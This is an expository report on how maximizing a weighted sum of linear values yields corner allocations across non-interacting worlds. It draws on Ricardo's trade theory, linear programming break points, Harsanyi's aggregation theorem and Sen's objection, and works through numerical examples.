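# Specialization and Corner Allocations When Linear Values Are Combined in a Weighted Sum

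## How a weighted sum of linear values assigns each world to one value

People who want different things can still agree on one rule for using what they own. A common rule is to maximize a weighted sum. The parties express how well an outcome serves each of them as a number, its utility, multiply each utility by an agreed weight, and pick the outcome with the largest total. Welfare economists judge policies by such sums, and the usual argument for them rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Since 2017 a small literature has applied the idea to parties who live in regions of the universe that can never exchange goods or messages. If every party's utility also grows in strict proportion to the resources spent on it, maximizing the weighted sum gives all of a region's resources to one party's aim. When two aims are nearly tied in a region, a tiny change in the weights can switch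 all of its resources from one aim to the other.

### Worlds that cannot interact

A world here means a region with its own resources and decision-makers and no causal link to any other region, such as a very distant part of ordinary space or a separate universe. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks reality probably contains vast numbers of civilizations in such regions, some inhabited by agents much like humans.

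Nobody can send anything from one world to another, but a person in one world may still care what happens in the others. Someone who thinks suffering is bad will usually think it bad wherever it occurs, so she has a stake in how strangers beyond her reach use their resources. A value here is anything that some agents want more of, whichever world it is in, and a utility function represents it. Some concerns are too narrow to count as values. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) imagines the Namuhs, a species that cares only about Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. People in our world can do nothing for them.

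Caring about other worlds gives a reason to want help from them, but not a reason to expect it. The usual argument for expecting it starts with the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, two separated people may each take $1,000, and anyone who declines gives the other $1,000,000. If both take, each gets $1,000, and if both decline, each gets $1,000,000. If only one takes, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Taking adds $1,000 whatever the partner does, so causal decision theory, which rates an act only by its effects, favours taking. If the partner is an exact copy in an exactly similar room, however, the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so each will almost certainly get either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how well things can be expected to go given that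 one does it, therefore favours declining, as does functional decision theory. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the partners were, because his choice has no effect on whether he gets the million. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, disagrees. He argues that in a perfectly mirror-symmetric universe, a man who throws a stone makes it certain that his double throws one too, and that this is as good as causing it for getting things done. The disagreement does not depend on perfect copies. By Lewis's arithmetic, causal and evidential decision theory already give different answers when a partner's choice has slightly more than a 50.05 percent chance of matching one's own.

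Agents in different worlds who reason alike are in a similar position. Each can serve only her own value or also serve the others' values, and her choice is evidence about theirs. In Oesterheld's simple symmetrical case, many agents whose decisions match perfectly each choose between producing some utility for themselves and producing some for one other agent picked at random. Since they all choose alike, if they help, each can expect to be helped once on average. Each agent therefore does better by helping whenever the same effort would do the other agent more good than it would do her, and her own value gets no priority. He admits that perfect symmetry is unrealistic. When worlds differ in size and in which values they are best suited to serve, "do as I do" no longer picks out a definite action, so he proposes that all the cooperating agents maximize the same weighted sum, the compromise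 utility function.

Whether the agents would do this depends on decision theory, which is a separate question from which allocation maximizes the sum and who gains from it. Somebody who sides with Lewis can still read the arithmetic as an account of what a binding agreement between worlds would achieve.

### The rule for each world

A value is linear if each further unit of resources spent on it in a given world raises its utility by the same amount, called the value's yield in that world. Yields can vary a great deal between worlds. For example, if a value favors more forest, a unit of effort will produce more forest in a wet world than in a dry one.

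The rule also needs values to be additively separable, which means that a value's total utility is the sum of separate contributions from each world. The worlds do not interact physically, but a value's content can still violate this condition. Oesterheld's examples include average utilitarianism and the wish that a certain theorem be proved at least once somewhere. A second proof adds nothing, so the worth of working on the theorem in one world depends on what people do in the others. Total utilitarianism is additively separable, because a happy life adds the same amount wherever the other lives are. Treutlein points out that the condition also excludes values with diminishing returns for some good across all worlds together, but he adopts it for simplicity.

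Write R_j for the resources of world j, x_ij for the units that go to value i there, y_ij for that value's yield there, and w_i for its weight. The weighted sum is

W = Σ_i w_i (Σ_j y_ij x_ij) = Σ_j (Σ_i w_i y_ij x_ij).

The first form adds up each value over all worlds, and the second adds up each world over all values. The only limit is that the x's in world j cannot total more than R_j, and no limit links two worlds. So the people in each world can make their own bracket as large as possible and ignore the other brackets.

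Moving one unit of resources from a value Q to a value P inside one bracket changes the sum by w_P y_Pj − w_Q y_Qj. Because the values are linear, this difference is the same for every unit moved. If it is positive, the sum keeps rising until Q has no units left. With any number of values, all of R_j therefore goes to the value with the highest product of weight and yield, and the world contributes R_j times that product to the total. An allocation that puts everything on one value is called a corner allocation. If two values tie for the highest product, every way of dividing the resources between them gives the same total, so the weighted sum does not determine the split.

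To follow the rule, the people in a world need to know the agreed weights and their own yields, but not what anyone else is doing. Oesterheld considers this very convenient, since agents who cannot talk to each other are bad at carrying out joint plans. Treutlein proves that if everyone maximizes the same sum with positive weights, the combined result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make it better for one value without making it worse for another. Any change that did so would raise the weighted sum, which is already at its maximum.

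Separability alone does not produce corners. In an example from Treutlein, Alice controls 10 units of a resource and Bob controls 5. Alice's value is linear, with a yield of 1 in both places. Bob's is separable but has diminishing returns, so that s units spent on it in one place produce √(2s). If each serves only their own value, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is √10, about 3.2. If Bob's utility instead has twice the weight of Alice's, the first units spent on his value in either place add far more to the weighted sum than they would if spent on hers. This advantage shrinks as spending rises and disappears at exactly 2 units, so both people put 2 units into Bob's value and the rest into Alice's, giving utilities of 11 for Alice and 4 for Bob. Raising the relative weight from 2 to 2.1 increases the 2 units only to about 2.2. With linear values, the advantage does not shrink as spending rises,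 so the allocation goes all the way to a corner.

### Three worlds and two values

The example below has two linear values, P and Q, and three worlds.

| World | Resources | Yield for P | Yield for Q | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 1 | supporters of Q |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 4 | supporters of P |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | supporters of Q |

Without a compromise, everyone pursues their own value in their own world. World 2 produces 100 for P, while World 1 produces 100 for Q and World 3 produces 1,000 for Q. The disagreement point (the utilities if there is no deal) is therefore 100 for P and 1,100 for Q.

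Suppose the allocation in all three worlds maximizes the same weighted sum, and let L be P's weight divided by Q's. P has the higher weighted yield in a world when L exceeds that world's threshold weight, which is Q's yield there divided by P's. The threshold weight is 0.25 in World 1, 4 in World 2 and 1 in World 3. When L rises past a world's threshold, that world's entire allocation switches from Q to P.

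| L | World 1 serves | World 2 serves | World 3 serves | Utility of P | Utility of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | Q | Q | Q | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.25 to 1 | P | Q | Q | 400 | 1,400 |
| 1 to 4 | P | Q | P | 1,400 | 400 |
| above 4 | P | P | P | 1,500 | 0 |

For L between 0.25 and 1, P and Q each gain 300 over the disagreement point, all from a swap between the two small worlds. Each unit that World 1 moves from Q to P lowers Q by 1 and raises P by 4, and each unit that World 2 moves from P to Q lowers P by 1 and raises Q by 4. Each pair of moves therefore raises both values by 3, and the worlds can make 100 such pairs.

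The swap helps only because each side controls the world better suited to the other's value. Had P's supporters controlled World 1 and Q's supporters World 2, each side would have served its own value, and the result would have been P 400 and Q 1,400 without any agreement. So specialization alone doesn't show that a compromise has achieved anything. Oesterheld gives the example of a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. If each becomes more efficient the more of one product they make, both should specialize, but each can simply make their own favourite. If efficiency is constant and the same for both products, each ton a monarch uses for the other's product reduces their own by as much as it adds to the other's, so they gain nothing by trading. World 3 is like the second case, because moving a unit there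 takes 1 from Q and gives 1 to P, however many units have already moved.

World 3 adds nothing to the gains, but it holds five-sixths of all the resources, so whichever value it is assigned to gets most of the total. For L between 1 and 4, it is assigned to P. Q's supporters, who contributed 1,100 of the 1,200 units, end with 400, though they would have had 1,100 by staying out. The outcome is still Pareto optimal. Treutlein raises the same objection with a two-player game in which the weights come from a standard method for putting utilities on a common scale. Maximizing the weighted sum then requires the first player to give up 1 so that the second can gain 3, and the second player has nothing to offer in return.

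Equal weights (L = 1) produce a tie in World 3, so any split of its 1,000 units between P and Q gives the same weighted sum. Q's supporters would come out ahead only if fewer than 300 of those units went to P. Equal weights also mean little until the parties fix the scales of their utility functions, since multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If P's function is multiplied by ten, its yields become 40, 10 and 10, and at L = 1 all three worlds are assigned to P and Q gets nothing.

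On a graph with P's utility on the horizontal axis and Q's on the vertical, the Pareto frontier is the line of outcomes that cannot be improved for one value without loss to the other. It starts at (0, 1500) and falls gently to (400, 1400) as World 1 switches from Q to P, losing 1 of Q for every 4 of P gained. World 3 switches next, at a rate of one for one, which takes the frontier down to (1400, 400). World 2 switches last, losing 4 of Q for every 1 of P gained, and the frontier falls steeply to (1500, 0). The disagreement point (100, 1100) lies well inside the frontier. The part of the frontier that is better for both sides runs from (100, 1475) through the corner at (400, 1400) to (700, 1100).

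Maximizing the weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line of slope −L outward until it last touches the frontier. For almost every L, it touches at one of the four corners, and only the corner at (400, 1400) benefits both sides. The parties can reach another point that both would accept only if the weights are exactly at a threshold, 0.25 or 1, and they have a further rule for dividing the tied world. The allocation changes only at a threshold, so raising L from 0.26 to 0.99 moves no units, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 moves a thousand.

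This raises two questions. The first is how large the gains from specialization are, which depends on how often worlds differ in their yields as sharply as Worlds 1 and 2 do and have the wrong people in charge. The second is how much the gains, and especially their division, depend on the exact weights. When L moves from just below 1 to just above it, the two sides' utilities still add up to 1,800, and only the side with the larger share changes.

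## Specialization in trade theory and linear programming, 1817 to 1977

In their work on international trade, economists studied the gains from specialization, and the jumps in allocation that come with it, long before anyone asked how separate worlds might cooperate. In the classical theory, labour stays inside each country, much as resources stay inside each world, and each country chooses what to make with its labour.

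### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817, supposed that two countries can each make cloth and wine, with these amounts of labour for a year:

| | Men needed for the cloth | Men needed for the wine | Wine given up for one unit of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 |

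The last column is calculated from the other two. In England, the 100 men who make a unit of cloth could have made 100/120 of a unit of wine, and in Portugal, the 90 men could have made 90/80. Portugal needs fewer men for either product, yet Ricardo argued that it should make wine and import cloth, because it can trade the wine for more English cloth than the same labour could make at home.

Let p be the price of a unit of cloth, measured in wine. An Englishman who makes cloth earns p/100 units of wine a year, and one who makes wine earns 1/120, so cloth earns more in England whenever p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. In Portugal cloth earns more only when p is above 1.125. At any price between the two, every Englishman earns most by making cloth and every Portuguese by making wine. At 5/6 the English earn the same either way, so every division of their labour is equally good. The same is true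 of the Portuguese at 1.125.

The price of cloth here corresponds to P's relative weight between two values. A worker's yearly output is a yield, and England's threshold of 0.83 is its yield for wine divided by its yield for cloth. A world's threshold weight is calculated the same way.

If England has 220 men and Portugal has 170, each can make exactly one unit of each good by itself, for a total of 2 units of each. If both specialize, England makes 2.2 units of cloth and Portugal makes 2.125 units of wine, which is more of both goods from the same labour. In Ricardo's example, one unit of cloth is exchanged for one unit of wine. England then uses the work of 100 men to get wine that would have taken 120 men to make at home, and Portugal uses the work of 80 men to get cloth that would have taken 90.

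Johnson, McKenzie and colleagues, in the encyclopedia articles collected as *International Trade*, give the same price range. They credit John Stuart Mill with the principle that determines the price within that range, which is that the amounts people want to buy must equal the amounts on sale. Morales Meoqui disputes this reading of the example in *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers*. He argues that Ricardo did not leave the terms of exchange open, did not mean the four numbers to measure the gains from trade, and did not give Portugal a productivity advantage. These objections concern what Ricardo meant and do not affect the arithmetic.

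Under Mill's principle, prices differ from weights in that demand can bring them to rest exactly at a threshold. Suppose people in both countries spend half their income on each good. With 220 men in England and 170 in Portugal, the price settles at 2.125/2.2, about 0.97, and both countries specialize. If England were ten times as large and all 2,200 Englishmen made cloth, there would be 22 units of cloth for 2.125 of wine, and cloth would be so cheap that many of them would switch to wine. The price therefore settles at the English threshold, about 0.83, where England is indifferent between the two goods. Demand then determines how it divides its labour, with about 970 men making wine and 1,230 making cloth. Deardorff describes these as the two possible outcomes of the textbook model with two countries and two goods. Either both countries specialize completely and gain from trade, or one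 makes both goods and that country does not gain or lose.

A compromise utility function has no counterpart to demand, because linear values have no diminishing returns. Once the parties set the weights, nothing moves them toward a threshold, and nothing determines how to divide a world whose uses are tied in weighted value.

Ricardo also wrote that if England found a much better way to make wine, the two countries might "exchange employments", with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. With his numbers, this happens once English wine takes fewer than about 88.9 men to make. A drop from 120 men to 89 leaves the pattern of specialization unchanged, but a further drop to 88 reverses it. Near that point, the two countries give up almost the same amount of wine for a unit of cloth, so the world gains very little from specialization.

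### Corners and break points

In the late 1940s mathematicians and economists gave this kind of problem a general form. Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming* that he came to it in 1947 as a mathematical adviser at the Pentagon, where the Air Force wanted a faster way to plan deployment, training and supply. Planners had relied on rules of thumb set by those in charge because they could not compute the best plan. Dantzig replaced these rules with a single quantity to maximize or minimize. In a linear program, that quantity is a weighted sum of the decision variables, and the constraints are also linear. He also devised the simplex method for solving such problems, and in June 1947 he took the model to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced it to other economists.

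A linear limit such as "England has 220 men" excludes everything on one side of a flat boundary, and several such limits together leave a region with flat sides, straight edges and corners. Maximizing the objective means sliding a flat surface across this region, like the sloping line in the three-world example. The last place the surface touches is a corner, or a whole edge or side that includes corners. Klee and Kleinschmidt (1990) state in *Geometry of the Gass–Saaty Parametric Cost LP Algorithm* that on any region of this kind with at least one corner, a linear function that has an upper bound reaches its maximum at a corner.

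*The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) gives a method for finding every solution that can be best as the relative weight of two objectives changes. The method starts at a corner that is best for one objective alone and gradually shifts weight to the other. That corner remains best until a break point, where a neighbouring corner replaces it, and so on until all the weight is on the second objective. In Ricardo's example, with 220 and 170 men, raising the price of cloth relative to wine from zero gives three corners. Below 0.83, both countries make only wine, 3.96 units in all. Between 0.83 and 1.125, they make 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. Above 1.125, they make only cloth, 4.09 units in all.

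The best allocation jumps at a break point, but Holder (2010) explains in *Parametric LP Analysis* that the best value of the objective changes continuously, in straight segments, and that the set of best solutions stays the same inside each segment. Because the value does not jump, an error in the weights is easy to miss. Suppose the parties in the three-world example ought to use a relative weight of 1.01 for P but use 0.99. Judged by the correct weight, they get a total of 1,804 instead of 1,814, a loss of about half a percent, but P gets 400 instead of 1,400. Holder's practical reason for studying break points is that the numbers in a model are often estimates. He lists uses in finding undesirable job assignments in the US Navy and in designing regions for allocating donor livers.

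When Dantzig first presented the theory to a large meeting, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the model only where its axioms hold. Dantzig later agreed that the world is nonlinear, but added that linear constraints can approximate most of the curved relationships that planners meet. If a chain of short straight pieces replaces a smooth curve, a small change in the weights moves the best point by only one short piece at most of the break points. A long straight piece, such as the one World 3 contributed in the three-world example, produces a large jump.

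### Efficient production where nobody trades

Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, separated this theory from markets. He described production as a list of activities, each of which turns some goods into others in fixed proportions and can run at any scale. He called an output efficient if it is Pareto optimal in quantities of goods instead of utilities. He then showed that a feasible output is efficient if and only if there are prices at which no activity makes a profit and every activity in use breaks even. These prices follow from the technology and the efficiency requirement, so they exist even if nobody buys or sells anything.

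If both goods sell for 1 in Ricardo's two-country example, a year of English labour is worth 0.01, because 100 men make a unit of cloth in a year, and a year of Portuguese labour is worth 0.0125, because 80 men make a unit of wine. English cloth and Portuguese wine break even. English wine would cost 1.2 and Portuguese cloth 1.125, both above the selling price, so England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine.

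This gives comparative advantage its general form. When separate places each turn their own resources into several goods at constant rates, production is efficient exactly when there is one set of positive prices, the same everywhere, at which each place makes only the goods that yield the most value from its resources. The same rule would apply to one person who owned all the labour in England and Portugal. Koopmans's example of a problem without a market was the routing of empty railroad cars, for which there are no price quotations at different locations. If weights replace prices and worlds replace countries, this becomes the rule for assigning each world to a value. By Treutlein's theorem, maximizing a weighted sum gives a Pareto optimal result. When values are linear, it also follows from Koopmans's result that every Pareto optimal allocation maximizes some weighted sum with positive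 weights, even if the parties chose it for reasons unrelated to weights.

How closely the weights determine the allocation depends on where the allocation lies on the frontier. Koopmans notes that at a corner, infinitely many sets of prices fit the same output. At Ricardo's corner, making one more unit of cloth means giving up 1.125 units of wine, while making one unit less allows only 0.83 more units of wine, so any price of cloth between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine fits. On a flat stretch, as at the thresholds in the three-world example, only one price ratio fits, and a whole range of outputs is consistent with it.

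Koopmans also asked whether managers who know only the prices could together run an economy. Under his rules, they cut back activities that lose money, expand profitable ones, and keep those that break even at their present level. He claimed only that these rules would preserve an efficient state once the economy had reached it. At a tie, the managers therefore keep dividing resources as they did before, but civilizations that have never been in contact have no shared earlier division to continue.

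With more than two countries and goods, comparing countries in pairs is not enough. McKenzie (1953), in *Specialisation and efficiency in world production*, took up the problem of efficient specialization, and in his later encyclopedia article he gives a test for it. Assign each country to one good, and compare only assignments that give each good the same number of countries. The efficient assignment is the one for which the product of all the labour requirements is smallest. In this made-up case, the entries are the workers needed for one unit:

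| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Country B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Country C | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose A makes good 1, B makes good 2 and C makes good 3. No two countries can improve on this by shifting labour between their two goods, because a swap would raise the product of their labour requirements from 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 × 5 = 5. But if all three move together, A to good 2, B to good 3 and C to good 1, the product for the three countries falls from 8 to 1 and the output of every good doubles.

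Worlds that all maximize the same weighted sum can never end up in the inefficient arrangement. For A to prefer good 1 to good 2, good 1 must have at least twice the weight of good 2. For B, good 2 must have at least twice the weight of good 3, and for C, good 3 must have at least twice the weight of good 1. No positive weights satisfy all three conditions.

Trade theory is less helpful on who benefits. Harry Johnson, writing in the same encyclopedia, distinguishes two sources of gain from trade: consumers can replace expensive goods with cheaper foreign ones, and producers can move to what they make best. Worlds that cannot ship anything can gain only in the second way. Johnson also points out that trade may hurt some people inside a country. Economists who want to avoid weighing one person's welfare against another's therefore call trade a gain only in the sense that the winners could compensate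 the losers and still be better off. Worlds cannot send each other compensation, so the only way to make up a loss to one value is for some world to devote more resources to it.

### A continuum of goods

With two countries and two goods, a country switches all its labour from one good to the other at once. Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model*, simplified the theory by assuming infinitely many goods, numbered from 0 to 1 in order of the home country's comparative advantage. If a good z takes a(z) hours of labour at home and a*(z) hours abroad, the ratio A(z) = a*(z)/a(z) falls as z rises. The home country makes a good when its labour cost there is no higher than the cost abroad, so the home wage divided by the foreign wage must be at most A(z). The relative wage therefore determines a borderline good, and the home country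 makes everything before it while the foreign country makes everything after it.

Demand then determines the relative wage. In their main case, people everywhere spend fixed shares of their income on the various goods. The more goods the home country makes, the larger the share of world spending that goes to its goods, and the higher its relative wage must be for trade to balance. This condition gives a rising curve that crosses the falling curve A(z) once, at the equilibrium wage and the borderline good.

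Suppose the two countries have equal numbers of workers, people spend equally on all goods, and A(z) falls from 4 to 1/4 at a constant percentage rate. The borderline good is at 0.5 and wages are equal. If the foreign labour force doubles, the borderline moves to about 0.40 and the home wage rises to about 1.32 times the foreign wage. Home workers stop making the goods they were only slightly better at and keep making the rest. A smaller increase in the foreign labour force would move the borderline less.

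Each good still comes entirely from one country, except the borderline good. *Comparative Advantage and Optimal Trade Policy* (Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues, 2013) uses this model to work out a country's best tariffs, and lists kinks in the world's production frontier among the difficulties. It gets around the kinks by solving a separate small problem for each good, which works because utility in the model is a sum over goods. The people in each world can ignore the other worlds for a similar reason.

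Dornbusch and colleagues also considered what happens as the countries become alike. When the less efficient country in each industry adopts the better technique, A(z) flattens. If the techniques become identical, the curve is horizontal, and specialization is, in their words, "indeterminate and inessential". The model then no longer determines which country makes which good, and the choice does not affect output.

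### Many worlds ranked by relative yield

The same ranking works for two values and many worlds of equal size. Worlds replace goods, the two values replace the two countries, and the relative weight replaces the relative wage. Deardorff mentions Eaton and Kortum's 2002 extension of the continuum model, which makes technologies random. Drawing the yields from a probability distribution helps here too. The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not a result from the trade literature.

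Let r be the natural logarithm of a world's yield for P divided by its yield for Q, and let L be P's weight divided by Q's. A world serves P when r is above −ln L. Raising L lowers this cut-off, and worlds whose r was just below it switch from the corner where they serve only Q to the one where they serve only P. The share of worlds serving P therefore changes at a rate that depends only on how many worlds are near the cut-off.

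Suppose r has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, which measures how much worlds differ. With s = 1, a world one standard deviation from the mean is about 2.7 times better at one value than the average world, and with s = 0.01 it is only about 1 percent better. The share of worlds serving P is Φ(ln L / s), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. At equal weights the share is 50 percent. Raising P's weight by 1 percent increases the share to about 50.4 percent if s = 1, and to about 84 percent if s = 0.01.

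The gain from specialization also depends on s. Suppose the two values' yields vary equally, so that a world with log relative yield r has a yield of e^(r/2) for P and e^(−r/2) for Q. If every world splits its resources evenly, P gets half of what it would get from all the worlds together. If instead each world specializes at equal weights, P gets the half of the worlds where its yield is higher, and these contain a fraction Φ(s/2) of everything P could get. Specialization therefore multiplies P's total by 2Φ(s/2), and Q's by the same factor. Each side would also get half of its possible total, on average, if it controlled a random half of the worlds and made no agreement, so in that case the factor measures the gain from cooperating.

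At other weights, the factors are 2Φ(s/2 + ln L / s) for P and 2Φ(s/2 − ln L / s) for Q. Both sides do better than under an even split only when ln L is between −s²/2 and s²/2.

| Spread s | Gain factor for both values at L = 1 | Share of worlds serving P at L = 1.01 | Factors for P and Q at L = 1.01 | Weights L at which both gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 50.4% | 1.39 and 1.38 | 0.61 to 1.65 |
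| 0.1 | 1.04 | 54.0% | 1.12 and 0.96 | 0.995 to 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.004 | 84.0% | 1.68 and 0.32 | 0.99995 to 1.00005 |

The division is most sensitive to errors in the weights where specialization adds least. When s falls by a factor of ten, the gain falls by about the same factor, and the range of weights that both sides would accept shrinks by a factor of about a hundred. In the last row, Q's supporters could gain 0.4 percent from specialization at exactly equal weights, but a 1 percent error in the weights would lose them two-thirds of what an even split would give them. Parties in that position lose almost nothing by splitting every world evenly. The later claim that each universe would specialize in one value raises the same question about how much universes differ.

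A mixed population is harder to handle. If half the worlds have s = 1 and the other half have s = 0.01, then at equal weights both values get about 1.21 times what they would get from an even split. If P's weight rises by 1 percent, P's factor goes to about 1.53 and Q's falls to about 0.88, so Q's supporters would have done better without the deal. Nearly all of the gain comes from the worlds that differ widely, but how it is divided between P and Q depends on the worlds that are nearly alike.

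The choice in each world depends only on the product of weight and estimated yield, so an error in the yield has the same effect as an error in the weight. If everyone overestimates P's yield by 1 percent in every world, the result is the same as if P's weight were 1 percent too high. Errors that differ from world to world do less harm. With s = 1 and independent errors in r with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain factor at equal weights falls only from 1.38 to about 1.35, and the worlds still divide evenly because about as many are misassigned in one direction as in the other. But agents who expect cooperation because they reason alike have some reason to expect that they will make the same mistakes about yields.

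## Weights, ties and shared goods in welfare economics and fair division, from 1955

Buyers' demand sets the prices in a market, while the weights in a compromise between values must come from elsewhere. Welfare economists have an argument for maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Economists who study fair division have found ways to set them, and have also worked out how much of a division remains undecided once the weights are fixed.

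### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group whose members have preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes that come with probabilities. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that the group does the same. The main requirement of expected utility theory is independence. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains it, if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. The group's preferences depend on its members' through a unanimity condition: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must have the form

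W = β_1 U_1 + β_2 U_2 + … + β_n U_n + γ,

where U_i is the utility of member i, β_i is a fixed weight and γ is a constant that affects no choice.

Every lottery gives a list of expected utilities, one for each member. By the unanimity condition, the group is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. A coin toss between two outcomes has a list halfway between theirs. Since the group also follows expected utility, its utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes. A function that turns the average of two lists into the average of their utilities must be a weighted sum plus a constant. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) proves a version of the theorem along these lines.

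Suppose the supporters of P and Q in the three-world example are the two members of a group. Serving Q in World 3 produces utilities of 400 for P and 1,400 for Q, and serving P there produces 1,400 and 400. Suppose also that the group likes these two outcomes equally. A coin toss between them gives each side an expected 900, and so does an even split of World 3. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the group must therefore like the even split as much as either lopsided outcome. If it prefers the split for being fairer, it violates one of those assumptions.

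The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries, so a linear value here is risk-neutral. Someone who holds it is indifferent between a guaranteed 50 units of a world's resources and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

Harsanyi thought these assumptions almost trivial (quoted in Mongin 1994), and they are too weak to determine the weights. A group that ranks outcomes by P's utility minus Q's satisfies all of them, because it is indifferent whenever P and Q both are. To make every weight positive, d'Aspremont and Mongin require that the group prefer any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two members always agree, weight can also be shifted from one to the other without changing any decision. Theorists rule this out by assuming that, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference.

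Equal weights also require that the ranking stay the same when members exchange utilities. That condition only helps if the utilities are already on a common scale, and choosing the scale amounts to choosing the weights. Weymark (2012) therefore refers to "weighted utilitarian" rules in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and adds conditions that make the weights equal.

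The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. It fails if members' probabilities differ, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out, and civilizations that cannot compare evidence may well disagree about probabilities. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a group that violates the unanimity condition only slightly has a utility function close to a weighted sum. With linear values, however, two nearly identical sums can lead to very different allocations.

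### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality* that a sum of utilities ignores how unequally they are distributed. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, repeats the objection with an example in which two people divide a fixed income. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any income as the other, a "pleasure-wizard". The sum is largest when the pleasure-wizard has more income, so the disabled person gets less income as well as less utility from the same income.

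Suppose, for instance, that they divide an income of 100, and that an income of y gives the disabled person a utility of √y and the pleasure-wizard 2√y. The sum is largest when the disabled person has 20 and the pleasure-wizard has 80, with utilities of about 4.5 and 17.9. An equal division gives about 7.1 and 14.1. Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off and also gain less from extra income. He does not claim that worse-off people always gain less. If the disabled person gained more from the next unit, the sum would favour them.

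Sen quotes Harsanyi's reply that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between different people's "equally urgent human needs". At an equal division of the 100, the next unit of income would do the pleasure-wizard twice as much good as the disabled person. On Harsanyi's view, refusing it to the pleasure-wizard would mean counting their need for less merely because they are well off in other ways. Harsanyi made a similar complaint against the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, which he said would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of everyone who enjoys good fortune. He had argued as early as 1955 that a wish to reduce inequalities of welfare must not enter social judgements at all. Sen examines this argument in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

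This reply assumes that we can already tell when two needs are equally urgent. We may be able to do that for two people's incomes, but it is much harder for two values such as more forest and less suffering, where the weights are supposed to provide the comparison. Harsanyi's argument therefore doesn't help us choose the weights.

Sen also considers whether a utilitarian could avoid the problem by defining utility so that a person's gain from an extra unit of income always equals its social importance. He thinks few people would then object to maximizing the sum, but only because the principle would have so little content. In practice this means adjusting the weights until the division one already favours maximizes the sum, which works only when returns diminish. The table shows how much of the 100 the disabled person receives as their relative weight rises, first with the square-root utilities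 and then with linear utilities of y and 2y.

| Relative weight of the disabled person | Income with diminishing returns | Income with linear utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | anything from 0 to 100 |
| 2.1 | 52.4 | 100 |

The last column shows corner allocations again, because linear utilities have no diminishing returns to stop the transfer. Even a tiny gap in utility per unit produces one. If the pleasure-wizard got only 1 percent more utility from each income than the disabled person did, equal weights would leave the disabled person with 49.5 under diminishing returns and nothing under linear utilities. Sen remarks that when everyone has the same utility function with diminishing returns, maximizing the sum leads to equality, though only by "serendipity". With linear utilities, if two people get the same utility from each unit, every division between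 them gives the same sum, so maximizing it does not favor equality.

Sen also doubted that Harsanyi's theorem is about utilitarianism, because a function that represents someone's choices between lotteries need not measure how well off they are. Mongin and Pivato (2018) separate this technical doubt from the ethical objections. The doubt matters less for the compromise between worlds, where utility only has to represent what the supporters of a value want.

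### Markets with linear utilities

Splitting something between parties with linear utilities takes more information than the weights contain, and a market can supply it through budgets. In a model named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers have fixed budgets and there is one unit of each of several divisible goods. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines an equilibrium as prices and purchases at which every buyer gets the best bundle they can afford and every good with a positive price sells out. With linear utilities, each buyer spends only on the goods that give them the most utility per unit of money.

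Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that solving a single maximization problem gives the equilibrium. *Matching Markets* (2021) explains that the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximize the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. If the budgets are equal, this is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities.

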